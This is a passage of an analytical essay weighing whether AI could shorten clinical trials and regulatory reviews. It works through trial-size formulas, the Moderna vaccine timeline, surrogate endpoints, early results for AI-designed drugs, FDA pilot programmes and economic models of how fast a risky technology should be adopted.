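By convention, a trial succeeds if the difference it measures is at least 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that, the true improvement has to be about 2.8 standard errors. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × σ × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so testing a drug that works twice as well takes a quarter as many patients. The table applies the formula to a made-up trial whose hospitals recruit 40 patients a month and follow each for a year.

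| Effect (δ/σ) | Patients in each group | Months to recruit both groups | Months in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 80 | 92 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 20 | 32 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 5 | 17 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 1 | 13 |

The first doubling of the treatment's effect saves five years, and the last saves four months, because by then nearly all the remaining time is follow-up. A large effect also shortens the follow-up if it appears early, but whether it does depends on the disease.

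A recent psoriasis trial had an effect of the size Amodei has in mind. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that after 16 weeks a new pill, zasocitinib, had completely cleared the skin of 36.5% of patients, compared with 13.9% of those taking an approved rival. The equivalent formula for percentages gives about 54 patients per group to detect a difference that large, and about 190 to detect one half as large. The trial had about 300 in each group. Takeda, the drug's maker, submitted results from nearly 3,000 patients in its application to sell it.

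Safety probably accounts for much of the gap. By the rule of three, if none of 100 patients has a serious side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that aren't life-threatening, an international guideline from 1994 calls for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug, including at least 100 for a year. It says a company may need more people if the benefit is small or uncertain, but it doesn't allow fewer if the benefit is large. Treating the last of those 100 people for a year would alone take all the time in Amodei's estimate.

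### The COVID-19 vaccines

Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which he says regulators approved in nine months. They carry genetic instructions for one of the virus's proteins, which the body makes and learns to attack. The American company Moderna developed one of the first two.

| Date in 2020 | Step | Days since the design |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January | Moderna and US government scientists settle the design | 0 |
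| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July | The large trial begins | 196 |
| 16 November | Moderna reports the first results | 308 |
| 30 November | Moderna applies for authorisation | 322 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises emergency use | 340 |

The nine months run from the first dose to the emergency authorisation. Moderna's vaccine did not get full approval until January 2022, but by then any adult in the US who wanted it could have had it.

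Several of the usual delays almost vanished for Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine. Scientists designed it within two days of the publication of the virus's genome, because they had learned from related viruses which protein to target. Moderna prepared the large trial while the first small one was still running. The US government ordered 100 million doses in August, before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so a lack of money didn't hold up the work. The large trial recruited 30,000 volunteers in less than three months, and the FDA reviewed the results in 18 days instead of the usual year or more.

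Moderna still had to wait for the vaccine to take effect and for people to catch the virus. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only infections that began at least two weeks after the second dose. The FDA also wanted at least half of the participants to have had two months of follow-up after their second dose.

The first results of Moderna's trial made the vaccine's large effect obvious. Of the 95 people who had fallen ill, 90 had received the placebo. If the vaccine had done nothing, the chance of such an uneven split would have been far below one in a billion billion. But the large effect probably didn't save much time. Moderna had planned its final analysis at 151 cases, and two weeks later it had 196, so the trial of a somewhat weaker vaccine would have finished almost as soon. The trial was quick mainly because the epidemic was spreading fast and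 because governments and companies had prepared for it. Although the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases, the trial needed 30,000 people because only about 1 in 80 of those on the placebo fell ill.

The vaccines are good evidence that determined organisations can remove most of the waiting in a trial. They're weaker evidence for Amodei's claim about effect sizes, and weaker still that a better designer could speed up development, since designing the vaccine instantly would have saved only two of the 342 days between the genome's publication and the authorisation.

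Amodei goes further and says that approval arguably should have come after about two months. By mid-May, two months after the first dose, Moderna had reported that the first eight volunteers tested had antibodies that blocked the virus in the laboratory. The FDA would have had to accept this as evidence that the vaccine protected people. The vaccine did protect people, but nobody could have known that in May. Even the full trial was too small to detect a heart inflammation that later affected roughly one in 10,000 young men who had the vaccine.

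### Success rate, speed and size of effect

Ruxandra Teslo disputes the idea that better drugs would mean much faster trials in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026). Teslo is a geneticist who co-founded a project to make trials cheaper and more plentiful. She attributes the one-year estimate to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In the published transcript, Patel, not Amodei, supposes that trials take a year, while Amodei says they will be "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Her criticism still applies to Amodei because he gives an estimate of about a year in his essay.

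Teslo distinguishes a trial's chance of success, which most AI work in biology tries to improve, from its speed. Speed depends on tasks such as recruiting 1,000 patients at 10 hospitals, satisfying unclear rules and shipping vials that must stay cold, which a company has to do even if it is almost certain its drug works.

This is correct but incomplete, because Amodei's argument is about a third variable, the size of the effect. A drug that is certain to extend life by two weeks needs an enormous trial, while one with an even chance of curing everyone needs only a small one. Teslo's conclusion follows if AI only gets better at picking drugs that work slightly. If AI finds drugs that work much better than today's, trials can shrink, at least until follow-up and safety requirements become the limiting factors.

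A higher success rate can also bring a treatment sooner without shortening any trial. If each candidate's chance of approval rose from about 8% to 18%, it would take five or six candidates on average to get one approved, instead of about 13. For a disease where companies try one approach after another, patients could get a treatment many years sooner.

Teslo also argues that using AI to develop better drugs would depend on data from trials. Large trials mostly confirm whether a drug works, while small early ones show researchers how it behaves in the body and how the disease responds. AI systems for drug development learn mainly from experiments on cells and animals, which are a poor guide to people. To predict results in patients, they would need much more patient data, which she says can only come from trials. Each improvement in the AI would then have to wait for another round of trials.

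She overstates this slightly, because some human data comes from elsewhere. According to Takeda's head of research, scientists found zasocitinib's target by studying human genetics. Studying people who inherit a variant of a gene can suggest what a drug acting on that gene might do. But genetic evidence can also be misleading, and it can take a large trial to find out. Lipoprotein(a), a carrier of cholesterol in the blood, had strong genetic links to heart disease, yet in September 2026 Novartis reported that its drug pelacarsen, which lowers it, had failed to prevent heart attacks and strokes in a large trial.

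### Osteoporosis

Teslo's main example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, mostly in women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, because rats with their ovaries removed lose bone and respond to drugs much as patients do. Partly for this reason, 83.7% of phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed, compared with 57.8% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late development, which suggests that a high success rate isn't enough to make companies rush to develop new drugs.

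Trials of treatments to prevent fractures have to be large and long because fractures are rare and unpredictable, even in people with weak bones. A phase III trial follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

How much a better drug would help depends on how many fractures it prevents. Suppose patients on the existing treatment have one fracture per 100 people each year. The standard formula for trials that count events gives these numbers for an 80% chance of success.

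| Share of remaining fractures that the new drug prevents | Fractures the trial must record | People needed for a three-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 380 | 14,000 |
| 50% | 65 | 2,900 |
| 75% | 16 | 870 |

The top row falls within the range that Teslo reports. A drug as effective as the one in the bottom row would need a sixteenth as many people in its trial, so her own example is quite compatible with Amodei's argument. Companies could also run the trial for one year with three times as many patients, if the drug strengthened bones quickly enough.

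A drug that works well can still need a large trial to measure its risks. In 2016 Felicia Cosman and colleagues reported that romosozumab had reduced new spinal fractures by 73% in one year compared with a placebo. The trial enrolled 7,180 women, and its researchers also wanted to measure rarer fractures elsewhere in the body. In a second trial, of 4,093 women, 2.5% of those on romosozumab had serious heart or circulation problems in the first year, against 1.9% on an older drug. The American label now warns of heart attacks and strokes. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of 0.6 percentage points, a trial would need more than 9,000 people in each group, however strongly the drug affects bone.

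Slow trials also affect which diseases companies work on. Teslo cites a 2015 study of cancer research by the economists Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams, which found that private investment was 112% higher in blood cancers than in solid tumours. Drugs for blood cancers usually win approval on early measurements, so their trials are shorter and leave more of the patent's life to sell the drug. The study estimated that getting treatments to market a year sooner would raise research spending by 7% to 23%. If AI made drug design cheap but didn't speed up trials, much of the new effort would probably go to diseases with quick trials.

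### Measuring something sooner

A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement that a regulator accepts in place of the outcome that matters. For example, bone density can be a surrogate for fractures. Density changes in nearly every patient, but few patients break a bone during a trial, so a trial that measures density can be far smaller and usually shorter.

But a drug may improve the measurement without helping the patient. In 1990 Lawrence Riggs and colleagues found that sodium fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35% over four years. The new bone was weak despite its density. The drug didn't significantly reduce spinal fractures, and patients who took it had three times as many fractures elsewhere.

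To validate bone density as a surrogate, researchers therefore have to compare many trials of many drugs and check that the drugs that raised density more also prevented more fractures. Showing that people with thin bones have more fractures is not enough. Teslo says the effort to get the FDA to accept bone density took 12 years, and that the science did not cause the delay. Different companies had run the trials and held the data. Few of them had a reason to pay for the work, because any competitor can use a surrogate once the FDA accepts it. The approval procedure was also long and hard to follow. AI could have done the analysis faster, but it could not have made the companies share their data.

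AI might find new surrogates, and the need is greatest for ageing, where a trial that waited for deaths could last decades. Amodei thinks the most important missing tool there may be a biomarker that stays reliable when people design drugs to improve it. In an early attempt, Insilico Medicine's *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026) applied six "ageing clocks", which estimate a person's biological age from proteins in the blood, to 42 patients from a 12-week trial of the company's lung drug. All six gave a younger age after treatment. Nobody has shown that a drug which lowers these estimates makes people live longer, and treating a lung disease might change the proteins without slowing ageing. An AI that searched for molecules to lower these estimates could easily find drugs that, like fluoride, improve the measurement without improving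 health.

Regulators don't always accept early signs that a drug works, even for fatal diseases. In November 2026 the FDA refused to approve ivonescimab for a type of lung cancer. The drug had delayed tumour growth, but BioSpace's *Summit’s rejection, Isomorphic’s record $5B raise, obesity and Alzheimer’s in the spotlight* reports that the FDA found the evidence insufficient because patients had not lived longer.

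### Which diseases would have shorter trials

One reader replied to Teslo on Asimov Press that if every patient on a miracle drug were healthy after a few months, nobody would need 15 years of studies. This is convincing for people who are visibly ill. Patients with psoriasis, many infections and some severe genetic diseases can see the difference within weeks. Elexacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug, improved lung function by about 14 percentage points within four weeks, and its main trial needed only 403 patients and 24 weeks. It went from first human trial to approval in 1,043 days, about a third of the usual time, which strongly supports Amodei's view that drugs that work well move quickly. But that is still nearly three times his figure of one year. Better planning might remove much of the difference, as it did for the COVID vaccines, but most diseases will not get pandemic budgets.

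The reader's argument fails for drugs that prevent illness. Someone with osteoporosis usually feels well until a bone breaks, and a patient who avoided a fracture because of a drug looks the same as one who would never have had a fracture anyway. The same is true of drugs that prevent heart attacks, dementia or other diseases of old age. Trials of these drugs can enroll fewer people if the effect is large, but they have to last until enough people on the comparison treatment fall ill, unless a validated surrogate exists. Teslo is probably right that these trials will stay slow for many years after AI has become good at designing drugs.

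Trials for many cancers fall between the fastest and the slowest. Tumours shrink or grow within months, and patients with advanced cancers often die soon enough for a trial to measure survival quickly. Patients whose cancers are caught early may live for a decade or more whether or not the new drug works, so it takes a long time to prove that the drug improves survival.

### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

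If AI were already producing much better drugs, trial results should begin to show it, but there are few results so far. CNA reports that in March 2026 researchers counted 129 AI-assisted drug candidates in human trials, up from around 117 eight months earlier. The 129 candidates are spread across 69 companies, and most are still in early trials.

BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* gives success rates from PitchBook, a company that sells data on private investment. In phase I, 80% to 90% of drugs from AI-focused companies succeeded, compared with 40% to 65% for the industry. In phase II, the rates were 40% and 29%. PYMNTS reports a newer phase II figure of 45%. PitchBook suggests that the overall chance of approval could rise from about 8% to 18% if the early results persist.

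The BioSpace headline is much too confident. PitchBook's percentages match those in a 2024 paper by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues, who counted 21 successes among 24 drugs in phase I and 4 among 10 in phase II. If the true success rate were 29%, ten drugs would still produce four or more successes about a third of the time. The phase I result is harder to attribute to luck, but phase I mostly tests safety. The result suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules people can tolerate, but it is little evidence of whether those molecules treat the disease.

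Rentosertib, for pulmonary fibrosis, is the clearest example of an AI-designed drug, because Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of the drug's phase IIa trial in 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. That would be an impressive effect in a disease that normally gets steadily worse. But the trial split its patients into four groups, so the comparison is between 18 people and 17. The 95% confidence intervals overlap a good deal, at about 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for the placebo.

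Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase III trial had received a dose. The company plans to recruit 320 patients at 47 centres in China and treat them for 52 weeks. If the effect is as large as in the small trial, and patients vary as much, the trial would need fewer than 40 patients per group by the formula above. With 160 per group, it could detect an effect about half that size. This is a sensible precaution, since promising effects in small trials often turn out to be smaller in later ones.

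The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of phase III if all goes well. The 52 weeks of treatment are only a quarter to a third of that. Volunteers first took the drug in late 2021, so approval would come roughly eight years later, close to the median for all new drugs. Insilico found its candidate very quickly, in 18 months, but so far the drug has gone through trials at about the usual speed.

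Zasocitinib is further along. Takeda reports that it met all its main goals in two phase III trials, with about 70% of patients achieving clear or almost clear skin by week 16, and the FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in the first quarter of 2027. Its status as an AI drug is disputable. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes that Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations and worked on an already known target. Other candidates have failed, including one that companies dropped in phase I and another that failed in phase IIa. According to *Number of Diseases Cured by AI*, a public tally last checked on 25 November 2026, neither the FDA nor its European counterpart had approved any AI-discovered drug.

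This record weakens the claim that AI has already made trials faster or more successful. It isn't strong evidence against Amodei's prediction, which concerns a much more capable AI, because the drugs now in late trials come from the AI of five or ten years ago. Waqas Haque, an oncologist at the University of Chicago who helped compile the count of 129, expects many more AI drugs to enter trials over the next three years but doesn't expect regulators to approve them any faster.

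There are a few signs that AI is saving time within the trials themselves. Sanofi told Reuters that AI had let it skip a dose-selection study for its asthma drug lunsekimig, saving at least a year. If other companies can safely skip such studies, that would matter more than another fast discovery, because it would remove a step that must finish before the next can begin.

### Simulated trials

Some companies want to run trials on virtual patients before real ones. Emirates 24/7's *Can AI predict drug trial failures before they happen?* describes BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen. Its software uses DNA data to build simulated people who meet a trial's entry criteria, then applies a model of the drug to them. A simulation takes a month or less.

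In July 2026 the company gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before anyone knew the results. By the autumn, six of those trials had reported, and it had been right about five:

- It forecast an insignificant benefit from del-desiran, a Novartis drug for a muscle disease. Investors expected success, and the trial's failure erased $30 billion of the company's market value.
- It forecast success for a melanoma vaccine from Moderna and Merck, and for a pneumococcal vaccine from Vaxcyte.
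- It forecast a weak benefit from one heart drug, Wainua, and failure for another, ziltivekimab.
- It was wrong about pelacarsen, for which it had forecast success. The company's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue said they "got the mechanism wrong", because the model had ignored inherited differences in the size of the lipoprotein.

Sharing the forecasts in advance was good practice, and the one about del-desiran went against the market. But someone tossing a coin would get at least five out of six right about 11% of the time. If ten start-ups made their forecasts by tossing coins, there would be a 69% chance that at least one did at least as well as BioinvestGPT, and journalists would hear about that one. Five out of six is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 36% to over 99%.

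The software should also be compared with a well-informed analyst rather than a coin flip. An analyst who knows the phase II results and how often similar drugs have failed might be right 70% of the time. It would take about 150 forecasts to show that software with a true accuracy of 80% is more accurate than such an analyst. The forecasts should be probabilities, because people could argue about whether a verdict like "weak benefit" came true.

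BioinvestGPT also predicted failure for two phase III trials of Biogen's lupus drug litifilimab and for phase II trials of zasocitinib in two bowel diseases. Biogen's Diana Gallagher replied that only two drugs of this type have been approved for lupus, so software trained on past trials may be prone to predicting failure. When most drugs fail, a forecaster who always predicts failure will usually be right but will miss every drug that works.

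Better forecasts would still be valuable. The industry spends about $140 billion a year on human trials, mostly of drugs that fail, and QuantHealth, another simulation company, wants to help its customers run fewer failed trials. That would free patients and money for testing more promising drugs. But better forecasts would not shorten the trial of a good drug, because regulators would still want to see results in people. QuantHealth's own chief medical officer says human trials will always be necessary.

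Wrong predictions of failure would also be hard to find. A trial reveals when a simulation has wrongly predicted success, as with pelacarsen, but if a company believes a wrong prediction of failure, it won't run the trial, and a drug that works will go unused. Companies could catch such mistakes by occasionally testing a drug that was predicted to fail, if they could persuade patients to volunteer.

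## Can regulators decide faster, and should they?

The FDA's final review takes about 1.3 of the 13.5 years that a typical successful drug needs. If the agency decided instantly, the total would fall to 12.2 years, only 1.1 times faster. But regulators control much more of the schedule than the final review, because they also decide what evidence a company must collect.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this arrangement approval regulation. The regulator requires a firm to test its product and uses the results to decide whether the firm may go on to the next step. They note that the main cost of such a system is the experiments before the decision, not the decision itself. A regulator could therefore become faster in two very different ways, by reviewing the same evidence more quickly or by requiring less of it.

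### What AI can shorten

An approval takes as long as four things together: gathering the evidence, preparing the documents, waiting in the queue and the review.

AI probably helps most with preparing documents. Anthropic says its model Claude cut the time the drug company Novo Nordisk takes to draft clinical study reports from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Anthropic sells Claude to Novo Nordisk, so it isn't an independent source, and people still have to check the drafts. But language models are good at writing up known results.

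The effect on queues is harder to predict. Suppose that applications arrive at random and one office handles them in turn. If the office is busy for a share u of the time, then

average wait = review time × u/(1 − u)

If an office needs 10 days per application and is busy 90% of the time, applicants wait 90 days on average. If AI halves the review time and the number of applications stays the same, the wait falls to about four days. If applicants also use AI to file twice as many applications, the wait is 45 days, and if they file 2.2 times as many, it is nearly 500 days. These numbers are only illustrative, because real agencies have many reviewers and legal deadlines. But a regulator that adopts AI more slowly than its applicants could easily end up with longer queues than it has now.

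Regulatory review involves reading and checking evidence, which AI can speed up, and judging whether a benefit justifies a risk. AI can do least to speed up gathering the evidence, because much of that time is spent recruiting patients and waiting for outcomes.

### The FDA's own AI tools

The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa for all its staff on 2 June 2025. The agency said employees were already using Elsa to speed up reviews of trial plans, shorten scientific evaluations and choose which factories to inspect first. Elsa can also summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels and write code. The announcement included no measured times. The FDA Group's *FDA Launches Its AI Tool 'Elsa' Ahead of Schedule* quotes an anecdote from Marty Makary, the agency's commissioner at the time, in which a reviewer told him that a task that had taken two to three days now took six minutes.

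Taken literally, that is about 200 times faster. But if such tasks fill a tenth of a reviewer's week, the reviewer gets through only 1.1 times as much work. The output also needs checking. In July 2025 CNN reported that FDA employees had seen Elsa invent studies and misrepresent real ones, and one employee called it unreliable for anything they had no time to double-check. Employees also said Elsa could not open many of the documents companies submitted. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a reviewer who has to look up every cited study loses much of the time saved.

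The FDA can decide quickly without AI when it wants to. It authorised Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine 18 days after the application. In June 2025 it announced vouchers for drugs of national priority, aiming to review them in one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. It prioritises these applications by assigning senior staff to them, which it can't do for every application at once. AI might let it give every application something closer to that treatment.

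### Reforms of 2026

Most of the FDA's reforms this year concern early trials. In April it asked for comments on a proposed pilot programme, described in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026), which would test whether AI can help companies recruit patients, choose doses, spot safety problems and decide sooner whether to continue. Much of the notice consists of questions about how to measure success, such as what to compare the AI-assisted trials with. In July, Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* that companies and academics had replied by asking the agency to clarify its goals and choose specific metrics.

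A second April announcement may matter more. Akin Gump's *FDA Makes Moves to Modernize Drug Development, Clinical Trial Paradigm* (2026) describes two trials that report their results to the FDA in real time, so that development can continue without a break between phases. Gaps between trials take up about 17 months of a typical programme. Closing them would save slightly more time than making the final review instant, and would leave the evidence unchanged.

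In August the FDA described what it thinks takes up time before and around the first human trial. According to its *America Must Address Early Clinical Development* (2026), the agency's guidance was not written for phase I, so companies are unsure what it needs and submit too much for fear that it will put the trial on hold. They get one advisory meeting to settle every question about toxicity, trial design and manufacturing. After the FDA lets the trial proceed, hospitals still have to complete an ethics review, sign contracts and enrol patients.

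The formal review is short. An American company must file an Investigational New Drug application (IND) and may start the trial 30 days later unless the FDA objects. An AI that did the FDA's reading instantly would save at most those 30 days. Clearer instructions could save far more. Mondaq's *The Race For Clinical Trials* reports that the FDA suggested they could save 6 to 12 months, which would be 4% to 7% of the 13.5-year total.

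The FDA (2026) opened applications for its Expedited IND Pilot on 15 September. Each company works with a research institution that advises it on its application, and the FDA reviews the parts as they arrive. National Law Review's *FDA Opens Applications for New Pilot to Shorten Drug Approval Times* explains that the legal standards stay the same and the agency still makes the final decision. The FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions by 18 December, according to Mondaq's *FDA Launches Expedited IND Pilot Program, Begins Accepting Applications*.

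The idea is sensible, but the pilot will be weak evidence of how well it works. The pilot includes only ten programmes, and the FDA will pick the strongest proposals, which would probably have moved faster than average anyway. The advisers also apply jointly with the companies they advise, so they are not an independent check.

The most ambitious plan comes from ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds risky medical research. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) describes a programme, launched on 30 September, for trials that never formally stop. New drugs would join a standing trial and share one control group, simulated patients would help with the design, and AI agents would handle the paperwork for opening sites. Sharing a control group is a well-tested way to reduce the number of patients needed, but the rest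 of the plan is still a call for proposals.

### Reactors and environmental permits

Nuclear licensing involves a lot of paperwork. The American company NuScale said it spent over $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing the application for its first small reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) then took about 41 months to complete its technical review, finishing in 2020. In July 2025, Idaho National Laboratory announced that it would use a Microsoft AI system to draft the engineering and safety reports that such applications need, and that people would check the drafts. This could considerably reduce the time spent writing, but much of the two million hours was spent on the engineering that the documents describe.

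The measured improvements in the NRC's review times so far have explanations other than AI. The NRC took about 22 months to review NuScale's second application, for a more powerful version of a reactor whose basic design the staff already knew. In 2025, the year the president ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, the NRC finished its safety evaluation of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Familiarity and deadlines can apparently cut review time by a third to a half, and nobody has yet published a comparable figure for AI.

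The best measurements for environmental permits cover single tasks. The British government says its tool Extract turns an old planning document or map into usable data in about three minutes, compared with one to two hours by hand. It also says that a large housing development typically waits 18 months for approval. In the United States, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory is building AI tools that search past environmental reviews and sort public comments. The full reviews that federal agencies completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of three and a half years.

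A rule change has had a much larger effect than any of these tools. In April 2025 the US Department of the Interior introduced emergency procedures to complete environmental assessments in about 14 days. These had previously taken up to a year. The next month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review. Officials can read existing studies in that time, but they cannot survey the birds that nest at a site in spring if no study has covered them.

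### Notification instead of approval

Australia lets companies start early trials without the national regulator's prior approval, except for some high-risk biological treatments. Under its Clinical Trial Notification scheme, a hospital or university ethics committee reviews the trial's science and safety. The company then notifies the regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which doesn't review the data beforehand but can inspect or stop the trial. An American trial must go through both an ethics board and the FDA.

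Mondaq reports that companies can give the first dose within five to six weeks. Teslo says the whole start-up process is about twice as fast as in the US, but she relies on informal interviews with people in the industry. She wants the US to copy the scheme for most ordinary drugs, with better-qualified ethics boards, and to keep prior approval for cases such as new gene therapies. *For PDUFA VIII, the most valuable incentive may be time*, an opinion article in BioSpace, similarly argues for regulating well-understood drugs more lightly.

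The main worry is that a second reviewer might catch a danger that the first one missed. This worry has some merit, but prior approval doesn't guarantee safety. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered organ failure within hours of taking an antibody called TGN1412, although both the British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. To compare the systems properly, we would need the rate of serious injuries per volunteer under each, and such injuries are so rare that detecting a difference would take a great many trials.

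### Would competition loosen the rules elsewhere?

China has already cut its time limit for reviewing trial applications from 60 working days to 30 for some innovative drugs. Its hospitals can also enrol patients two to three times faster than American ones, according to FDA figures that Mondaq cites, and China accounted for 39% of the world's registered trials in 2024. The FDA cites foreign competition to justify its own reforms. It contrasts phase I trials that "may take up to two years" in America with nine months in China. This compares an upper limit with what may be a typical case, so the real gap is probably smaller. The agency has also proposed halving the application fee, a saving of about $2.3 million, for drugs whose early trials take place in the US.

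Companies can move an early trial abroad without giving up the American market, because the FDA will generally accept the data. But they still need the FDA's approval to sell to Americans, whatever regulators elsewhere decide, and the size of that market gives the agency a great deal of power. In 2022 it refused to approve sintilimab, a lung cancer drug whose supporting trial had been conducted only in China. Competition between regulators is therefore likely to loosen the rules for early trials and other work that can move abroad much more than the rules for selling the product.

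AI could strengthen this pressure. If companies had ten times as many candidate drugs, a country that let them start trials in five weeks would attract more trials, along with the investment and expertise. Disasters create the opposite pressure. Thalidomide, a sedative that many countries sold in the late 1950s, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. An FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had held up its approval in the US, where very few children were affected. The US tightened its drug law in 1962, and other countries followed with stricter rules.

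### Legal limits and physical limits

Legislators can remove legal limits on how fast a technology is approved, such as a 30-day review period, but not physical ones, such as the ten years a side effect may take to appear. Many rules contain some of each. The requirement to treat at least 100 people for a year before approving a long-term medicine is a legal limit, but nobody can know what a year of treatment does until somebody has taken the drug for a year, which is a physical limit. If legislators repeal the rule, the drug arrives sooner, and patients and doctors find out what a year of treatment does afterwards.

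Some reforms only remove waiting, as when the FDA reviews an application in parts, while others reduce the evidence required. The agency's rare disease framework mostly does the latter. BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility* reports that it would judge treatments by the evidence researchers can realistically gather in small groups of patients, and that it follows an earlier route for diseases so rare that a randomised trial is not feasible. There is a good case for the framework, since only 5% of rare diseases have an approved treatment, but the time saved comes with more uncertainty about whether each treatment works. In November, Legal 500's *FDA Signals A “Fit-for-Purpose” Era For Rare Disease Developers* (2026) summed up the industry's reaction as "Show us", and public comment was still open.

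Regulation also slows a technology only if people obey it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. A court sent him to prison the following year, too late to prevent the births. Governments sometimes exempt their armed forces from rules that apply to companies. The law also would not slow down a superhuman AI of the kind Yudkowsky and Soares fear if it could act without permission. Regulation is therefore a less reliable basis for forecasting that a technology will stay slow than a biological limit such as how fast cells grow.

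### When it is best to go slowly

Economists have tried to work out how much delay is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy with many industries, each of which can switch to a new technology such as AI. The new technology raises growth, but it may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If the disaster comes, some industries will be unable to switch back. An industry should adopt the technology only when

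extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if the industry is stuck

Here μ (mu) is the current probability that the technology is of the dangerous kind. If it is, λ (lambda) is the yearly rate at which the disaster occurs, and η (eta) is the chance that an industry can't reverse its adoption. Each year without a disaster makes the technology look safer, so μ falls and more industries should adopt it, starting with the safest.

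In the paper's example, μ, the probability that the new technology is dangerous, starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, a disaster takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the last industry should adopt it after about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, the last industry should wait almost 60 years.

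Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why a better technology should spread more slowly. First, a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, and the damage keeps growing. Second, when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future, most of the value lies far ahead, so a delay of a few years loses little of it.

The result depends heavily on how quickly dangers appear. If a disaster would appear after two years on average instead of 20, and nothing else changed, the formula gives full adoption after about 11 years at the lower growth rate and 13 at the higher. An AI that found hidden dangers sooner could therefore justify much faster adoption.

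The figures of 40 and 60 years deserve little weight, because the 20% is just double the median answer of AI experts to a survey question about existential risk, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain such values are. Their argument about incentives is stronger. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt too early, so they suggest taxing early use or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous industries. They call the ban a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually refers to loosening rules. City AM's *Can Britain’s AI growth lab speed up innovation without risking safety?* describes a British sandbox that temporarily relaxes the rules for AI, with housing approvals and health care among its first targets.

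### When only use reveals the harm

In that model, society learns about the danger by waiting, whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this lab learning. He contrasts it with learning by doing, where people discover a harm only if they use the technology, and discover it sooner the more they use it.

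In a small example based on his model, a technology yields a benefit of 1 a year and has a 35% chance of also doing damage of 3 a year. The plan covers two years, and full use in the first year would reveal any harm by the start of the second. The expected result for a single year is 1 − 0.35 × 3, or −0.05, so a regulator who ignored the chance to learn from the first year would reject the technology.

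| Policy | Expected gain over two years |
|---|---|
| Never adopt | 0 |
| Adopt fully, withdraw if harm appears | 0.60 |
| Adopt fully, with no way of withdrawing | −0.10 |
| Adopt at 46% of full scale with no way of withdrawing, then expand if no harm appears | 0.10 |
| Wait a year for a laboratory test that catches half of all harms, then adopt if it finds none | 0.30 |
| Wait a year for a laboratory test that catches every harm, then adopt if it finds none | 0.65 |

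If people can easily give up the technology, trying it immediately is much better than refusing it, and better than waiting for a mediocre test. If they can't, waiting for a mediocre test is better than running a limited trial, and the trial is the best choice only when no useful test exists. A perfect test is better than a trial in either case, because nobody gets hurt while the regulator learns.

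Gans expects laboratory tests to work well for drugs and buildings but badly for technologies whose effects depend on how people respond. A new social media algorithm, for example, may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once millions use it. Better AI would strengthen the case for waiting a little, by improving laboratory tests, and the case for a cautious start, by helping regulators notice harm among early users. The worst case is an irreversible technology with no informative test, such as a hypothetical organism designed to spread in the wild.

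Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, put both kinds of learning into one model, in which a firm decides how far to scale up a technology and can't scale it back down. The firm knows more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than the public does. They prove that no policy does better in the worst case than a cap on how much the technology may grow in each period, raised as reassuring evidence comes in. The cap restrains a reckless firm, while a firm that privately learns of a danger may stay below it, as the public would want. Unlike the other policies with the same guarantee, this one never gives the regulator a reason to abandon it halfway.

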